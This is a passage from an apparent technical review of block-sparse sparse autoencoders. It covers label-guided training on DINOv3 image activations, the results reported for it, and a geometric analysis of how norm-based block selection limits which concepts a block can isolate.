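Chang and Krutsylo use labels to help keep each concept in one block. Their method, Guided Group Featurizers, trains a Vanilla block-sparse SAE on DINOv3 activations from photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For each category, it initializes one block with the main directions of that category's patch activations. After some ordinary training, it chooses blocks for each category and adds two terms to the loss. One term lowers the loss when a block reconstructs the difference between an object and its surroundings, and the other lowers it when a block is active on the object's patches.

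With 4,096 blocks and no guidance, one block reconstructed 21.4 per cent of the object–background difference. Guidance raised this to 42.8 per cent, while explained variance fell from 80.4 to 76.9 per cent. With 1,024 guided blocks, one block reconstructed 42.5 per cent of the difference and four reconstructed 52.1 per cent, so much of the information was still in other blocks. Most of the gain came from the two loss terms. Starting blocks in the right directions mainly helped them respond in the right places.

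Guidance requires labels, which are unavailable for concepts nobody has thought of, and Peng and colleagues still recommend SAEs for finding such concepts. Chang and Krutsylo therefore withheld about half the categories from guidance. After training, they used labels to choose the best block for each withheld category. These blocks detected 66.1 per cent of the image crops containing the object, compared with 57.2 per cent without guidance, at a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent. Guidance thus helped somewhat with categories it had not used, though these were also everyday objects.

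On the Manifold Zoo, a guided version with access to each concept's true contribution scored 0.98, compared with 0.97 for unguided Vanilla blocks, so the Vanilla design leaves little to improve on those data. The much larger effect on photographs suggests that real concepts are harder to keep in one block than the artificial ones.

### Selection by norm and separability

None of these four papers tests blocks on concepts that no flat boundary can separate, but the selection rules allow some predictions. With a threshold, as in the Group Lasso version, block g is active where

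‖W_gx + b_g‖ > θ

Here W_g and b_g are the block's encoder weights and offsets. The points where the block is inactive form a solid ellipsoid, which extends without limit in any direction that W_g maps to zero. This region is convex, so it contains the convex hull of any points in it.

In the six-cluster test, inner cluster A lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer clusters. A block that is inactive on all three must therefore be inactive at A's centre, so no such block can isolate A. But a block can isolate a ring around another cluster, because it can be inactive on the cluster and active on the ring. A single SpaDE latent, by contrast, can isolate a surrounded cluster but not a ring.

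Ranking the norms changes the result if blocks have offsets, as in the Vanilla version. Suppose cold, mild and hot weather lie at −1, 0 and 1, and k = 1, so only the block with the largest norm is active. One block has a constant norm of 0.5, and the other has a norm equal to the distance from zero. The constant block is then active only for mild weather, while the other is active for both cold and hot weather and distinguishes them by the sign of its value. The Grassmannian version has no offsets, so it selects the same blocks for an activation and any nonzero multiple of it, including its negative. Cluster A lies directly opposite outer cluster D, so any block active at one centre is also active at the other.

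Selecting by norm also relies on a concept's contribution being large whenever the concept is present. Fel and colleagues gave all the concepts in the Manifold Zoo the same average size because larger ones would otherwise take up most of the SAE's capacity. Even with equal average sizes, a segment or disc centred on zero includes points where the contribution is almost zero. If temperature lies on such a segment, the temperature block has a norm near zero for mild weather. The block then switches off, so its code is the same for a text about mild weather as for one that does not mention the weather.
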